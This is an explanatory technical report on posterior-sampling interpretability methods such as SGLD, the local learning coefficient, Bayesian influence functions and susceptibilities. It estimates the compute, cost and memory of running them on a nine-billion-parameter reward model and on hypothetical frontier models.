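# Can posterior-sampling interpretability be run affordably on frontier AI models?

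## What posterior-sampling diagnostics measure and how a run works

Posterior-sampling diagnostics study a trained neural network by making many slightly altered copies of it and recording how well each copy predicts chosen pieces of data. Across the copies, some pieces of data become harder or easier to predict together, while others vary independently. This pattern gives information about which training data support which behaviour. The methods need full access to the model and a good deal of computing, so a developer, outside evaluator or public body with a finished model has to decide whether a run is worth the price.

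*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied posterior sampling to a reward model, a network whose scores developers use to train chatbots. The model had nine billion parameters, which is about as large as published runs go. An ordinary benchmark exposed a fault in it. The model picked the better of two answers 88% of the time when that answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, but 42% of the time when the worse answer was. The benchmark results did not show what in the training data caused this. For each of 74,508 training comparisons, the sampling run estimated how far giving that comparison extra weight would raise or lower the model's error on each part of the benchmark. A run produces estimates like these, which somebody then has to interpret, and does not establish whether a model is safe.

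### The trained weights and their neighbourhood

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Its loss on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. For a language model, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a few examples (a minibatch) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

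Training produces one setting of the weights. Bayesian statistics instead uses a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior, which favours settings that predict the data well. The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add. The posterior probability of a setting w is therefore proportional to a starting ("prior") probability times exp(−n·L(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss on them. A slightly higher average loss makes a setting exponentially less probable.

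Nobody samples this full distribution for a large network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call the task computationally infeasible, and it would answer the wrong question in any case. The full posterior may spread its probability over many separate low-loss regions, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas an auditor has one particular model to examine. Researchers therefore confine the posterior to the neighbourhood of the trained weights, written w₀ here. A hard boundary around w₀ makes sampling awkward, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, used a Gaussian pull towards w₀ instead. The result is the localized posterior:

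p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and ‖w − w₀‖² is the squared distance from the trained weights, which is the sum of the squared changes in each weight. The localization strength γ sets the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. If the pull acted alone, each weight would spread around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is about 0.0045 at the γ of 50,000 that Wang and colleagues chose.

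The inverse temperature β sets how much the data count. At β = 1 and without the pull, the formula gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and smaller values of β flatten it. Theory recommends particular values for some purposes, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the product nβ as a single setting to tune, on the grounds that nobody knows the effective size of a dataset for a network trained by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 300, so their 74,508 comparisons counted only as much as 300 would at β = 1.

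γ alone would keep the copies near w₀, but the data term matters because it lets them move far in directions that don't change the loss and only a little way in directions that raise it. Gordon and colleagues tried removing this term in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) by setting nβ to zero, which makes the localized posterior a Gaussian around the trained weights with the same width in every direction. They could still take their measurements, but the results for different parts of the network were much more alike, so the method distinguished those parts less well.

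### Drawing samples, and the simplest thing to compute from them

The usual way to draw from the localized posterior is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which amounts to gradient descent with added random noise. It starts at w₀ and repeats one update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)·[ nβ·∇L(wₜ) + γ·(wₜ − w₀) ] + √ε·ηₜ

Here wₜ is the set of weights after t steps and ε is the step size. The gradient ∇L(wₜ), computed on a minibatch, moves the weights towards lower loss, as in training. The term γ·(wₜ − w₀) pulls them back towards their trained values, more strongly the further they have moved. The noise ηₜ is a new random number for every weight at every step, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation one. It keeps the weights moving instead of settling near a single point. The factor √ε scales the noise so that, for small enough steps, the chain visits each region roughly in proportion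 to its posterior probability. The match is approximate at best, and in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) the chains travelled well outside the intended neighbourhood.

Minibatches make SGLD feasible for large models. Older samplers need the gradient over the entire training set at every step, while an SGLD step takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step, as Lau and colleagues note. Kreer's and Wang's groups both used a variant that gives each weight its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large. Kreer's group found that this variant gave better results over a wider range of settings.

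One SGLD run from the trained weights is a chain, and a draw is a setting on the chain at which the program records losses. The simplest quantity to compute from a set of draws is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Its estimate is

LLC = nβ · [ (mean of L over the draws) − L(w₀) ]

The LLC estimate is the average rise in loss when the weights are perturbed, multiplied by nβ. If we ignore the pull toward w₀, and the loss rises quadratically in k directions around w₀ and stays flat in all the others, each of the k directions adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss of a draw. Steepness doesn't change this amount, because the chain travels less far along a steeper direction. Flat directions add nothing. Multiplying by nβ therefore gives an estimate of k/2, half the number of directions that the data constrain. A direction in which the loss rises more gently, as a fourth power, contributes a quarter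 instead of a half. Lau and colleagues define the LLC geometrically, as the exponent that governs how fast the region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. The two descriptions agree in these simple cases.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which are simple enough that mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC. The estimates tracked the true values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact values exist for ordinary networks, so there they compared the LLCs of models that differ in one respect. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites several studies in which the LLC changed during training when the model's behaviour changed in kind. A buyer therefore gets one number per saved model, which is useful mainly for comparison with another model's LLC. The number does not show which data are responsible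 for a model's behaviour.

### Why fluctuations reveal the effect of data

The other two outputs concern particular data. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a measured quantity φ, such as the loss on a test question, would change if training example A were given slightly more weight. The direct method is to change A's weight, sample the new posterior and compare φ with its original value, then repeat this for every other example. That is impractical for thousands of examples, but a short calculation makes it unnecessary.

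Take four draws, equally probable to begin with, and two training examples, A and B. The numbers are invented, and β is 1.

| Draw | Loss on A | Loss on B | φ | Probability once A's weight is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 28.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 26.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 23.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 21.4% |

Each draw starts with a probability of 25%, and the mean of φ is 3. Raising A's weight from 1 to 1.1 multiplies each draw's probability by exp(−0.1 × loss on A). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% gives the last column, where draws that predict A badly have lost probability to draws that predict it well. The mean of φ falls by 0.10 to 2.90 for a 0.1 increase in the weight, a rate of −1.

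The rate of change, −1, is also minus the covariance of A's losses and φ, which can be calculated without reweighting. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their own means. The deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for A's losses, and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for φ. Their products are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so the rate of change is −1. For B the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average zero, and giving B more weight does leave the mean of φ at 3.

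The agreement holds only for small changes. If A's weight doubles, the mean of φ falls by 0.76, not by 1. In general, the rate at which the mean of φ changes with the weight of example i is −β·Cov(φ, ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. Physicists have long used the same relation to predict a material's response to a field from its fluctuations without one. The relation is useful here because one set of draws from the unaltered posterior can be used to estimate this rate for every example.

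The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is this covariance with its sign reversed:

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

When φ is the loss on some query, a negative BIF means more weight on example i would lower that loss, so the example helps. Kreer and colleagues often divide the covariance by the product of the two columns' standard deviations, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1 and keeps a few erratic examples from dominating the results. They present the BIF as a successor to classical influence functions, which estimate the same kind of effect by inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a large network, that matrix is too big to compute directly and has no proper inverse. The BIF doesn't require the matrix, and in well-behaved models its leading term is the classical formula.

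A susceptibility describes a slightly different change. Instead of adding weight to an example, it shifts the whole mixture of data, from the original distribution to one in which a fraction h comes from some other source, such as legal text or computer code. Baker and colleagues define it as the rate at which the mean of φ changes with h, divided by nβ, and show that

χ(φ) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The new source may be a single training example, in which case ΔL is ℓᵢ − L. The susceptibility of φ to that example is then its BIF minus the average BIF of all the training examples. In the toy table, with A and B as the whole training set, the BIFs are −1 and 0 and the susceptibilities are −0.5 and +0.5. B looks neutral by one measure and harmful by the other because a larger share for B means a smaller share for A, which was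 helping. For a fixed φ the two measures always put the examples in the same order.

What a run measures depends on the choice of φ. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on some dataset, and Wang and colleagues used the losses on parts of their benchmark. Baker and colleagues wanted to study the model's internal organisation, so they let only one component of the network vary at a time, such as a single attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), and used the resulting rise in overall loss as φ. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value for a token meant that the head helped to predict it, and a positive value meant that the head hindered the prediction. They collected these values for many tokens and heads in a matrix, which they searched for groups of heads that respond to the same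 patterns. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation. They start from a desired change in φ and solve for the data weights that should produce it.

All these formulas describe how the posterior responds to a change in the data. A developer who acts on them will retrain the model, which is a different process. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict the results of retraining, on the hypothesis that training by gradient steps approximates Bayesian inference. The mathematics does not establish that hypothesis, so the case for paying for a run depends partly on experiments that retrain models and compare the results with the predictions.

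### One run from start to finish

The operator first loads the trained weights and chooses the measurement set, the examples whose losses the run will record at every draw. The run produces no results for examples left out of this set. Wang and colleagues included all 74,508 training comparisons and the benchmark's 1,327 prompts.

A chain then starts from the trained weights. At each sampling step, the program takes a minibatch (16 comparisons in their case), computes the loss in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass, adds the pull and the noise, and updates the weights. After 30 steps, the chain pauses at a draw. The program holds the weights fixed, runs the measurement set through the network, and records one loss per item. This takes only forward passes because the measurement doesn't need a gradient. The chain then resumes. Some operators discard the first draws, called the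 burn-in, to give the chain time to move away from its starting point.

Wang and colleagues took 100 draws from each of four chains. Every chain starts from the same trained weights but has its own random noise, so the chains can run one after another or at the same time on separate machines. The run produces a table of losses with a row for each item in the measurement set, called a loss trace, and a column for each of the 400 draws. The altered weights are then no longer needed, because every covariance is calculated from the traces. An auditor with a new question about items already in the table can answer it from the stored losses without running the model again.

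Researchers combine the chains in two ways. Kreer and colleagues pool all the draws and compute one covariance, which includes differences between the chains' averages. Baker and colleagues compute a covariance within each chain and average the results, which excludes those differences.

The number of sampling steps depends on how many chains and draws the operator wants and how far apart the draws are. Measurement is separate work that depends on the number of draws and the size of the measurement set. With the settings of Wang and colleagues, the chains took 12,000 steps and processed about 190,000 comparisons. Recording the loss of every training comparison at 400 draws took about 30 million evaluations, roughly 150 times as many. Each comparison takes more compute in a sampling step because of the backward pass, but nowhere near 150 times more, so measurement took more compute than sampling.

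Kreer and colleagues instead measure at every step of the chain, so they take many more draws for a given number of steps. Estimating the LLC takes little compute beyond the sampling steps themselves. Each step already computes the loss on its minibatch to get the gradient, and Lau and colleagues reuse those losses to estimate the average. By contrast, most of the compute in a BIF or susceptibility run over a large training set goes to measurement.

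### Who developed the methods

The methods behind these diagnostics predate large language models. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published SGLD in 2011 for Bayesian statistics on large datasets. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 for models as a whole. His singular learning theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour and the textbook approximations of Bayesian statistics fail. In 2013 he added a way to estimate the relevant quantity by sampling at a particular temperature. Lau and colleagues then defined a version of Watanabe's coefficient for the neighbourhood of a single trained network and used SGLD to estimate it. Susceptibilities and the local BIF followed in 2025 and use the same localized posterior.

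Much of this work came from Timaeus, a research organisation set up to apply singular learning theory to AI safety. Several of its leading members, including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, have since founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent, with researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution has a $160 million grant, announced in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The papers that introduced the LLC estimator, susceptibilities and the local BIF all have authors from Timaeus, and the nine-billion-parameter run came from Resolution. A buyer who wants a second opinion on the methods will therefore find few people outside these organisations who have run them at scale.

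## Estimating the compute, from a 9-billion-parameter run to a frontier model

A buyer can estimate the price of a run before renting hardware. Nearly all of the work is passing text through the model, so the estimate depends on the model's size, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and whether each token needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Developers count training compute in the same way, so it is natural to express a run's compute as a fraction of the compute that trained the model. Any figure below without a named source is either an assumption or a calculation from published settings.

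### What each token costs

A forward pass uses each weight about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters (weights) needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values inside the network. Each layer needs the intermediate-value derivatives from the layer above it before it can compute its own. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about 6ND for D tokens.

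*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training times and speeds that can be used to check the 6ND rule. A model with three billion parameters took 6,300 GPU-hours to train on 500 billion tokens (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip, or GPU). The rule gives 9 × 10²¹ operations for this run, or 397 trillion per second on each GPU, while the paper reports 415 trillion. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the rule gives 359 trillion and the paper reports 382 trillion. The rule therefore undercounts by about 5%, probably because it leaves out part of the attention computation, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. That work grows with the length of the text, so the undercount will be larger for very long documents.

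Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token. An SGLD step adds noise to every weight, active or not, but this takes perhaps a few dozen operations per weight, which is little compared with the compute needed to process the tens of thousands of tokens in each step.

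A sampling step therefore costs 6N operations per token, like a training step, and a measurement pass costs 2N. Suppose an operator takes K draws in all, with s sampling steps between one draw and the next, B tokens in each step's minibatch and M tokens in the measurement set. The work is then:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Sampling steps | 6N × K × s × B |
| Measurement passes | 2N × K × M |
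| The original training | 6N × D |

Adding the first two rows and dividing by the third gives the cost of the run as a share of training compute:

share = K(sB + M/3) / D

The formula weights measured tokens by one third because they need no backward pass. It leaves out burn-in, which adds c × b × B to the numerator if each of c chains discards its first b steps. Otherwise, the number of chains matters only through K, so running them in parallel on separate machines saves time without changing the total compute.

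The parameter count N cancels out, so sampling takes the same fraction of training compute for a nine-billion-parameter model as for one a hundred times larger, if both use the same number of draws, tokens and steps and were trained on equally many tokens. This assumes that K, the number of draws, doesn't need to grow with N. If larger models need more draws for equally steady estimates, the fraction will rise with N.

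The numerator, K(sB + M/3), is the number of ordinary training tokens that would take as much compute as the run. A developer who knows what a billion tokens of training costs can use it to estimate the run's cost directly. The numerator does not contain D, so training the same model for twice as long halves the share but does not change the compute needed for a run over a fixed measurement set.

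Sampling and measurement use equal compute when M = 3sB, where M is the number of tokens in the measurement set, s is the number of steps between draws, and B is the number of tokens per step. With 30 steps between draws and 32,768 tokens per step, M is about 2.9 million tokens. Below this size, sampling uses most of the compute, and adding data to the measurement set increases the total only slightly. Far above it, total compute is nearly proportional to the size of the measurement set.

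### The Gemma run as a test case

Wang and colleagues reported the settings and compute for their run on the nine-billion-parameter reward model, which they built from Google's Gemma 2. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. They say this is the main use of compute in their method.

The sampling steps and the measurement passes used comparisons from the same dataset, so compute can be measured in comparisons instead of tokens. Sampling accounts for 192,000. Each of the 29.8 million loss evaluations at the 400 draws counts as a third of a training comparison, so together they equal training on 9.93 million comparisons. The total is 10.13 million, and measurement accounts for 98% of it.

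The reward model was fine-tuned for one epoch, a single pass through 74,508 comparisons. The diagnostic run processed 10.13 million comparisons, so it took as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the reward model 136 times.

The benchmark's 1,327 prompts add a little to this. Each has six responses, a good answer and a bad one in each of three styles. If the program scored each response once, the extra work was equivalent to 3,981 comparisons, or about 5% more, which raises the total from 136 fine-tunings to 143. If it ran all nine pairings of good and bad answers separately, the total is 157. The program presumably also measured the original dataset's 2,504 faulty comparisons, since Wang and colleagues recognised them by their identical susceptibilities. These hardly change the ratio, because a fine-tuning on the original dataset would have included them too.

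When the measurement set is the whole training set, M equals D, and the formula reduces to K/3 plus a small amount for sampling. With 400 draws, K/3 is about 133, and sampling brings the total to 136. For any model and any dataset, measuring all of the training data with 400 draws would therefore take about 133 times as much compute as training on it once.

The dataset was small, though, at perhaps 93 million tokens, while the underlying Gemma model had first trained on trillions. If that earlier training covered 8 trillion tokens, the diagnostic run used about 0.16% as much compute. An auditor can therefore study every example in a fine-tuning set using a small fraction of the compute it took to train the model, but can't do the same for the pre-training data.

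Wang and colleagues needed a large amount of compute to calculate the susceptibilities, but they only had to do it once. They had to retrain the model for each new behavioural target, but they could reuse the susceptibilities, so each extra trial added less than 1% to the compute. This let them test several targets and strengths and repeat the main experiments with five random seeds.

### Why the Gemma run took 2,000 hours

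Counting operations gives the minimum work the hardware must do. The running time also depends on what fraction of the hardware's peak speed the software uses, and that fraction seems to have been low for the Gemma run.

The estimate needs the average length of a comparison. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the dataset, with about 82,000 comparisons, in which prompts averaged 96 tokens and responses 527. Each comparison has two responses, each read together with the prompt, for a total of about 1,247 tokens. These counts used a different model's tokenizer, so the length for Gemma may differ somewhat.

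At this length, the measurement passes processed 37 billion tokens and the sampling steps 0.24 billion, which takes 6.8 × 10²⁰ operations for a model with nine billion parameters. Two thousand hours is 7.2 million seconds, so each B200 performed about 95 trillion useful operations a second. The models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained at 382 to 415 trillion operations a second on the GH200, an older Nvidia chip, or 39 to 42% of its maximum. The Gemma run reached about a quarter of that speed on newer hardware. Assuming the B200's maximum is about 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the run used about 4% of it.

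A second posterior-sampling run was also slow. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that one LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 3.5 hours on one H200. The run used four chains of 100 steps, with 32 texts of 2,048 tokens in each step, or 26.2 million tokens in all. That works out at 86 trillion operations a second, roughly 9% of the maximum if the H200 and the GH200 are equally fast.

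Ordinary training can also use hardware inefficiently. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports reaching 21% of the hardware's peak speed in the main phase of pre-training, 14% when training on long texts and 8% in a phase with medium-length texts. The 4% for posterior sampling is lower than all three.

The published figures don't show the cause. One possibility is padding, in which a program adds blank tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. The chip then spends time processing the blanks. If the program had padded every response to 2,048 tokens, the chips would have performed about 311 trillion operations a second, or 14% of the assumed maximum. Number formats with more digits would also slow the arithmetic. The 2,000 hours may also include trial runs or pauses between sampling and measurement.

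At 40% of the assumed maximum, the same computation would take about 210 hours instead of 2,000. If a B200 rents for $5 an hour, which is also an assumption, the actual run cost about $10,000 and an efficient one would have cost about $1,000. A quote based on the hours of an earlier run may therefore include a lot of avoidable waste, while one based on operations alone is likely to be too low for a team running the software for the first time. A buyer can tell which kind of quote they have by asking for the number of tokens as well as the number of hours.

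### Three jobs on a model trained on 15 trillion tokens

The share of training compute needed varies greatly with what the auditor wants to measure. Three jobs show the range, all on a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Job (a) is one LLC estimate for the whole model, from 800 draws with 32,768 tokens each. The number of draws comes from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), which used four chains of 200 draws on a transformer with about three million parameters. The number of tokens per draw is an assumption, equal to 16 texts of 2,048 tokens. The estimator of Lau and colleagues needs no separate measurement passes, so M is zero, and with one step per draw the job processes 26.2 million tokens. Dividing that by 15 trillion gives 1.7 millionths of the training compute. The estimate for Pythia-6.9B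 used the same total number of tokens, in fewer and larger steps, so the assumed size is realistic for a model with billions of parameters. The job also requires computing the loss at the trained weights. The Pythia study used eight more batches for that, which adds less than 1%.

Job (b) is a BIF or susceptibility run with 2,000 draws over a measurement set of 100 million tokens. Wang and colleagues measured about as much data with a fifth as many draws. Measurement takes as much compute as training on 66.7 billion tokens (2,000 × 100 million ÷ 3), or 0.44% of the training compute. If the chain takes 30 steps of 32,768 tokens between draws, sampling adds 2.0 billion tokens and brings the total to 0.46%.

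That is a modest fraction for a large amount of information, but the 100 million tokens it covers are only one part in 150,000 of the training corpus. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which documents might matter.

Job (c) removes this limitation by measuring the whole corpus at each of the 2,000 draws. M then equals D, and the job takes 2,000/3, or about 667, times the compute of the original training. The sampling steps add too little to change this figure. Using fewer draws doesn't solve the problem, because three draws already take as much compute as training the model again, and three are too few to estimate a useful covariance.

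### Hours and dollars

The simplest way to convert these shares into hours is to use a developer's own records. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model built mainly for Indian languages. One phase of its pre-training covered 974 billion tokens and took about 25,147 H200 GPU-hours, or 26 per billion tokens. At that rate, job (a) takes about 40 minutes on a single GPU. Job (b) is equivalent to training on 68.6 billion tokens, so it takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, slightly less than the Gemma run.

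Developers of the strongest models rarely publish such records, so any cost estimate for a frontier model has to start from assumptions. The estimate here is for a model with 100 billion active parameters that trains at 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, the speed that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reached on the GH200. Training on a billion tokens then takes 417 GPU-hours, and training on 15 trillion takes 6.25 million. *EngGPT2* uses a rate of €2 per GPU-hour, mostly for A100s, an older chip. At an assumed $3 per hour for an H200 or GH200, the whole training run costs about $19 million in rented hardware.

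The table gives two cost estimates for each of the three jobs on this model. The first assumes the run is as efficient as ordinary training. The second scales up the hours from the published sampling runs, using the Pythia estimate for job (a) and the Gemma run for jobs (b) and (c), at $5 per B200 hour.

| Job | Share of training compute | GPU-hours at training speed | Price at training speed | Price at the speed of published runs |
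|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One LLC estimate | 1.7 millionths | 11 | $33 | $150 |
| (b) 2,000 draws, 100 million tokens | 0.46% | 28,600 | $86,000 | $600,000 |
| (c) 2,000 draws, whole corpus | 667 times | 4.2 billion | $12.5 billion | $88 billion |

With 1,000 GPUs, job (b) takes a little over a day at training speed. Job (c) would take 100,000 GPUs nearly five years. The costs of jobs (a) and (b) rise in proportion to the number of active parameters, so examining a model with a trillion active parameters would cost ten times as much, or between $860,000 and $6 million for job (b).

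Another way to estimate the cost for a frontier model is to start from its training cost. Suppose the final training run of a very large model cost $1 billion and covered 15 trillion tokens. Job (a) would then cost about $1,700, job (b) $4.6 million and job (c) $667 billion. These figures are probably too high, because at the speed and hourly price assumed above, training on 15 trillion tokens would cost $1 billion only if the model had more than five trillion active parameters. A smaller model trained on more data is more likely, and each job's share of the training cost falls as the number of training tokens grows. If the $1 billion covered 60 trillion tokens, job (b) would cost about $1.1 million.

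The shares also leave out all compute used after pre-training. In the Indic project, supervised fine-tuning alone took about 17,200 GPU-hours, compared with 25,147 for the main phase of pre-training. A diagnostic's share of the total compute used to make a model is therefore smaller than the formula gives.

These prices apply only if the operator already has software that can run posterior sampling on a frontier model. They cover rented computing time, not the work of the engineers who prepare the run or the analysts who interpret it. At $33 or even $150, computing time would be the smallest expense of an LLC estimate.

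### Trial runs and repeated measurements

Published GPU-hours often omit the attempts that came before the final run. The hours for the Indic model exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used about 34,000 GPU-hours for the experiments it reports and an estimated 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Adding 50% is therefore reasonable for a team that knows its tools. For job (b), this raises the price at training speed from $86,000 to about $130,000.

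Posterior sampling probably needs a larger allowance, because the operator has to find a workable step size, localization strength and inverse temperature for each new model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that tuning these settings mattered for their LLC results, whereas a rival measure of loss curvature hardly depended on its own settings. A sweep over four step sizes, three localization strengths and three inverse temperatures has 36 combinations. If each trial is the size of job (a), the sweep takes about 390 GPU-hours on the model with 100 billion active parameters and costs about $1,200.

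The same sweep takes far more compute if every trial has to run for as long as the chains in job (b). The sampling steps of job (b) take about 820 GPU-hours without any measurement, so 36 trials take about 29,500, slightly more than the job itself. If the operator also measures all 100 million tokens in each trial, the sweep costs about $3.1 million, equivalent to 16% of the original training compute. The budget therefore depends substantially on how long a trial must run before the operator can tell that the settings work.

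Repeating the measurement increases the compute needed in a similar way. Researchers who want to see when a behaviour appeared measure at many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They may also measure separate parts of the network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* did both with Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. It made 49,588 estimates, covering 144 individual components, 16 whole layers and the full model, each at 154 checkpoints and on two versions of a bracket-matching task.

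The researchers kept the compute low by making each estimate small, with two chains of 160 to 210 steps and eight texts of 128 tokens per step. The average estimate processed about 330,000 tokens, roughly an eightieth as many as job (a), and all the estimates together processed 16.5 billion. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the whole sweep used at most 5.5% of the model's training compute. The true figure is somewhat lower because a program that changes the weights of only one attention head can skip the weight gradients for the rest of the network. The researchers also limited tuning by calibrating the settings for attention heads at a single checkpoint, scaling them by hand for larger parts of the network, and using them at all 154 checkpoints.

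If each estimate had been as large as job (a), the sweep would have processed 1.3 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the model was trained on. On the frontier model with 15 trillion training tokens, 50,000 estimates of that size would take 8.7% of the training compute, or about 540,000 GPU-hours. Each estimate would cost $33, and all of them together about $1.6 million.

Better sampling can take more compute than wider coverage. The same study used a slower sampler for seven components at six checkpoints, which computes the gradient on the full batch and then accepts or rejects each move. It sampled 1,260 distributions, each with four chains of 2,048 iterations. If a batch held about 11,000 tokens, as a second batch in the study did, this took more than 110 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the sweep of 49,588 estimates.

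For job (b), running the diagnostics on ten checkpoints of the frontier model would take 4.6% of its training compute, or about $860,000 at training speed and $6 million at the speed of the Gemma run. Running them on 154 checkpoints, as many as the Pythia study covered, would take 70% of the training compute.

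## Memory, numerical precision and storage

An LLC estimate on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes only about 11 GPU-hours, but it needs more than one GPU because the model doesn't fit on one. Sampling also needs memory for several extra numbers per weight. Its steps are so small that they can be lost to rounding in the 16-bit formats developers usually use to store weights.

### Bytes per parameter

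The sampler that Wang and colleagues used stores four numbers for each model weight: its current value, its trained value (toward which the sampler pulls it), its gradient, and a running average of its squared gradient, which sets its step size. A careful operator adds a fifth, a 32-bit "master" copy of the current value. The program applies its small updates to this copy and rounds the result to 16 bits for the forward and backward passes. The noise needs no lasting storage because the program can generate each random number when it needs it.

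| Bytes per parameter | Posterior sampling | Training with Adam | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | – |
| Master weights | 4 | 4 | – |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 | – |
| Average of gradients | – | 4 | – |
| Fixed copy of trained weights | 2 | – | – |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 1 to 2 |

Sampling needs slightly less memory than training. Adam, the default optimizer for large models, keeps moving averages of both the gradients and their squares (Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025, *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?*). The sampler drops the average of the gradients, which saves four bytes per parameter, and adds two for the fixed copy. A developer can therefore fit a chain on the machines that trained the model. An organisation with just enough hardware to serve the model would need 7 to 14 times the memory it has.

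The pseudocode in *From Global to Local* shows that plain SGLD keeps no running average, so it needs only 10 bytes per parameter, while a version modelled on Adam keeps two and needs 18. In tests on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, the versions with one and two averages both estimated the LLC accurately over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. The average of squared gradients therefore seems worth storing, at four bytes per parameter, but the second average brought no clear gain.

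It may be possible to store the average of squared gradients in less memory. Kalra's group measured when Adam can replace parts of this average with their means, so that many weights share one number. They studied training, so their test would need repeating for sampling. The settings used by Wang's group give some reason to think sharing would work there too. Their sampler divides the step size by the square root of the average plus 0.1. If a gradient of total length 10 (an assumption) spreads evenly over nine billion weights, each entry is about 0.0001. The 0.1 then dominates, and every weight gets almost the same step size even without sharing.

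The totals exclude activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Activation memory grows with the number of tokens each GPU processes at once, and a program can reduce it by recomputing some activations instead of storing them. Measurement passes need far less memory because they have no backward pass, so the program can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

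### Fitting a trillion parameters

A nine-billion-parameter model needs 126 GB at 14 bytes per parameter, which fits on one GPU with 192 GB of memory and leaves some room for activations. The limit for a single GPU of this kind is about 13.7 billion parameters. The largest published runs are just below this limit, so they provide little evidence of how well the software works when an operator has to split a chain across many machines.

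Posterior sampling on a model with one trillion parameters needs 14 TB of memory, which fills 73 GPUs before counting activations. Training the model with Adam would take at least 84 GPUs, and inference 6 to 11. Sharding splits the memory load across GPUs, with each GPU permanently storing only its own slice of every list of per-parameter values. When the model reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their slices of that layer's weights, compute with the full layer, and then delete the slices they received. On the backward pass, they add up their gradients, and each GPU keeps the part for its own slice.

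The sampling update needs no further communication between GPUs, because the new value of a weight depends only on its own gradient, average, trained value and random number, all of which are on the same GPU. If two GPUs holding different slices of the model start their random number generators from the same seed, the slices receive identical noise, and the chain no longer samples the intended distribution. GPUs that hold copies of the same slice, however, must all use the same noise, or the copies diverge.

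Measurement can run on much smaller groups of GPUs than the chain because it needs only the current weights, which take 2 TB in 16-bit form and fit on 11 GPUs. The operator can keep the chain on the large cluster and send out a copy of the weights at each draw, so that the smaller groups record losses while the chain continues. For a run with 2,000 draws and a measurement set of 100 million tokens, measurement accounts for 97% of the compute, so most of the GPU-hours don't require training-scale memory.

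For a small job, loading the model will probably take longer than sampling from it. An LLC estimate, for example, takes 11 GPU-hours, or about nine minutes on 73 GPUs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the parameters active for each token, but memory depends on the total number of parameters. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 40 billion weights that process every token and 960 billion in experts, with 128 experts in each layer. If each token passes through eight experts per layer, it uses one sixteenth of the expert weights, or 60 billion, for a total of 100 billion active parameters. A 100-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, would need about as much arithmetic but only eight GPUs, compared with 73 for the mixture of experts.

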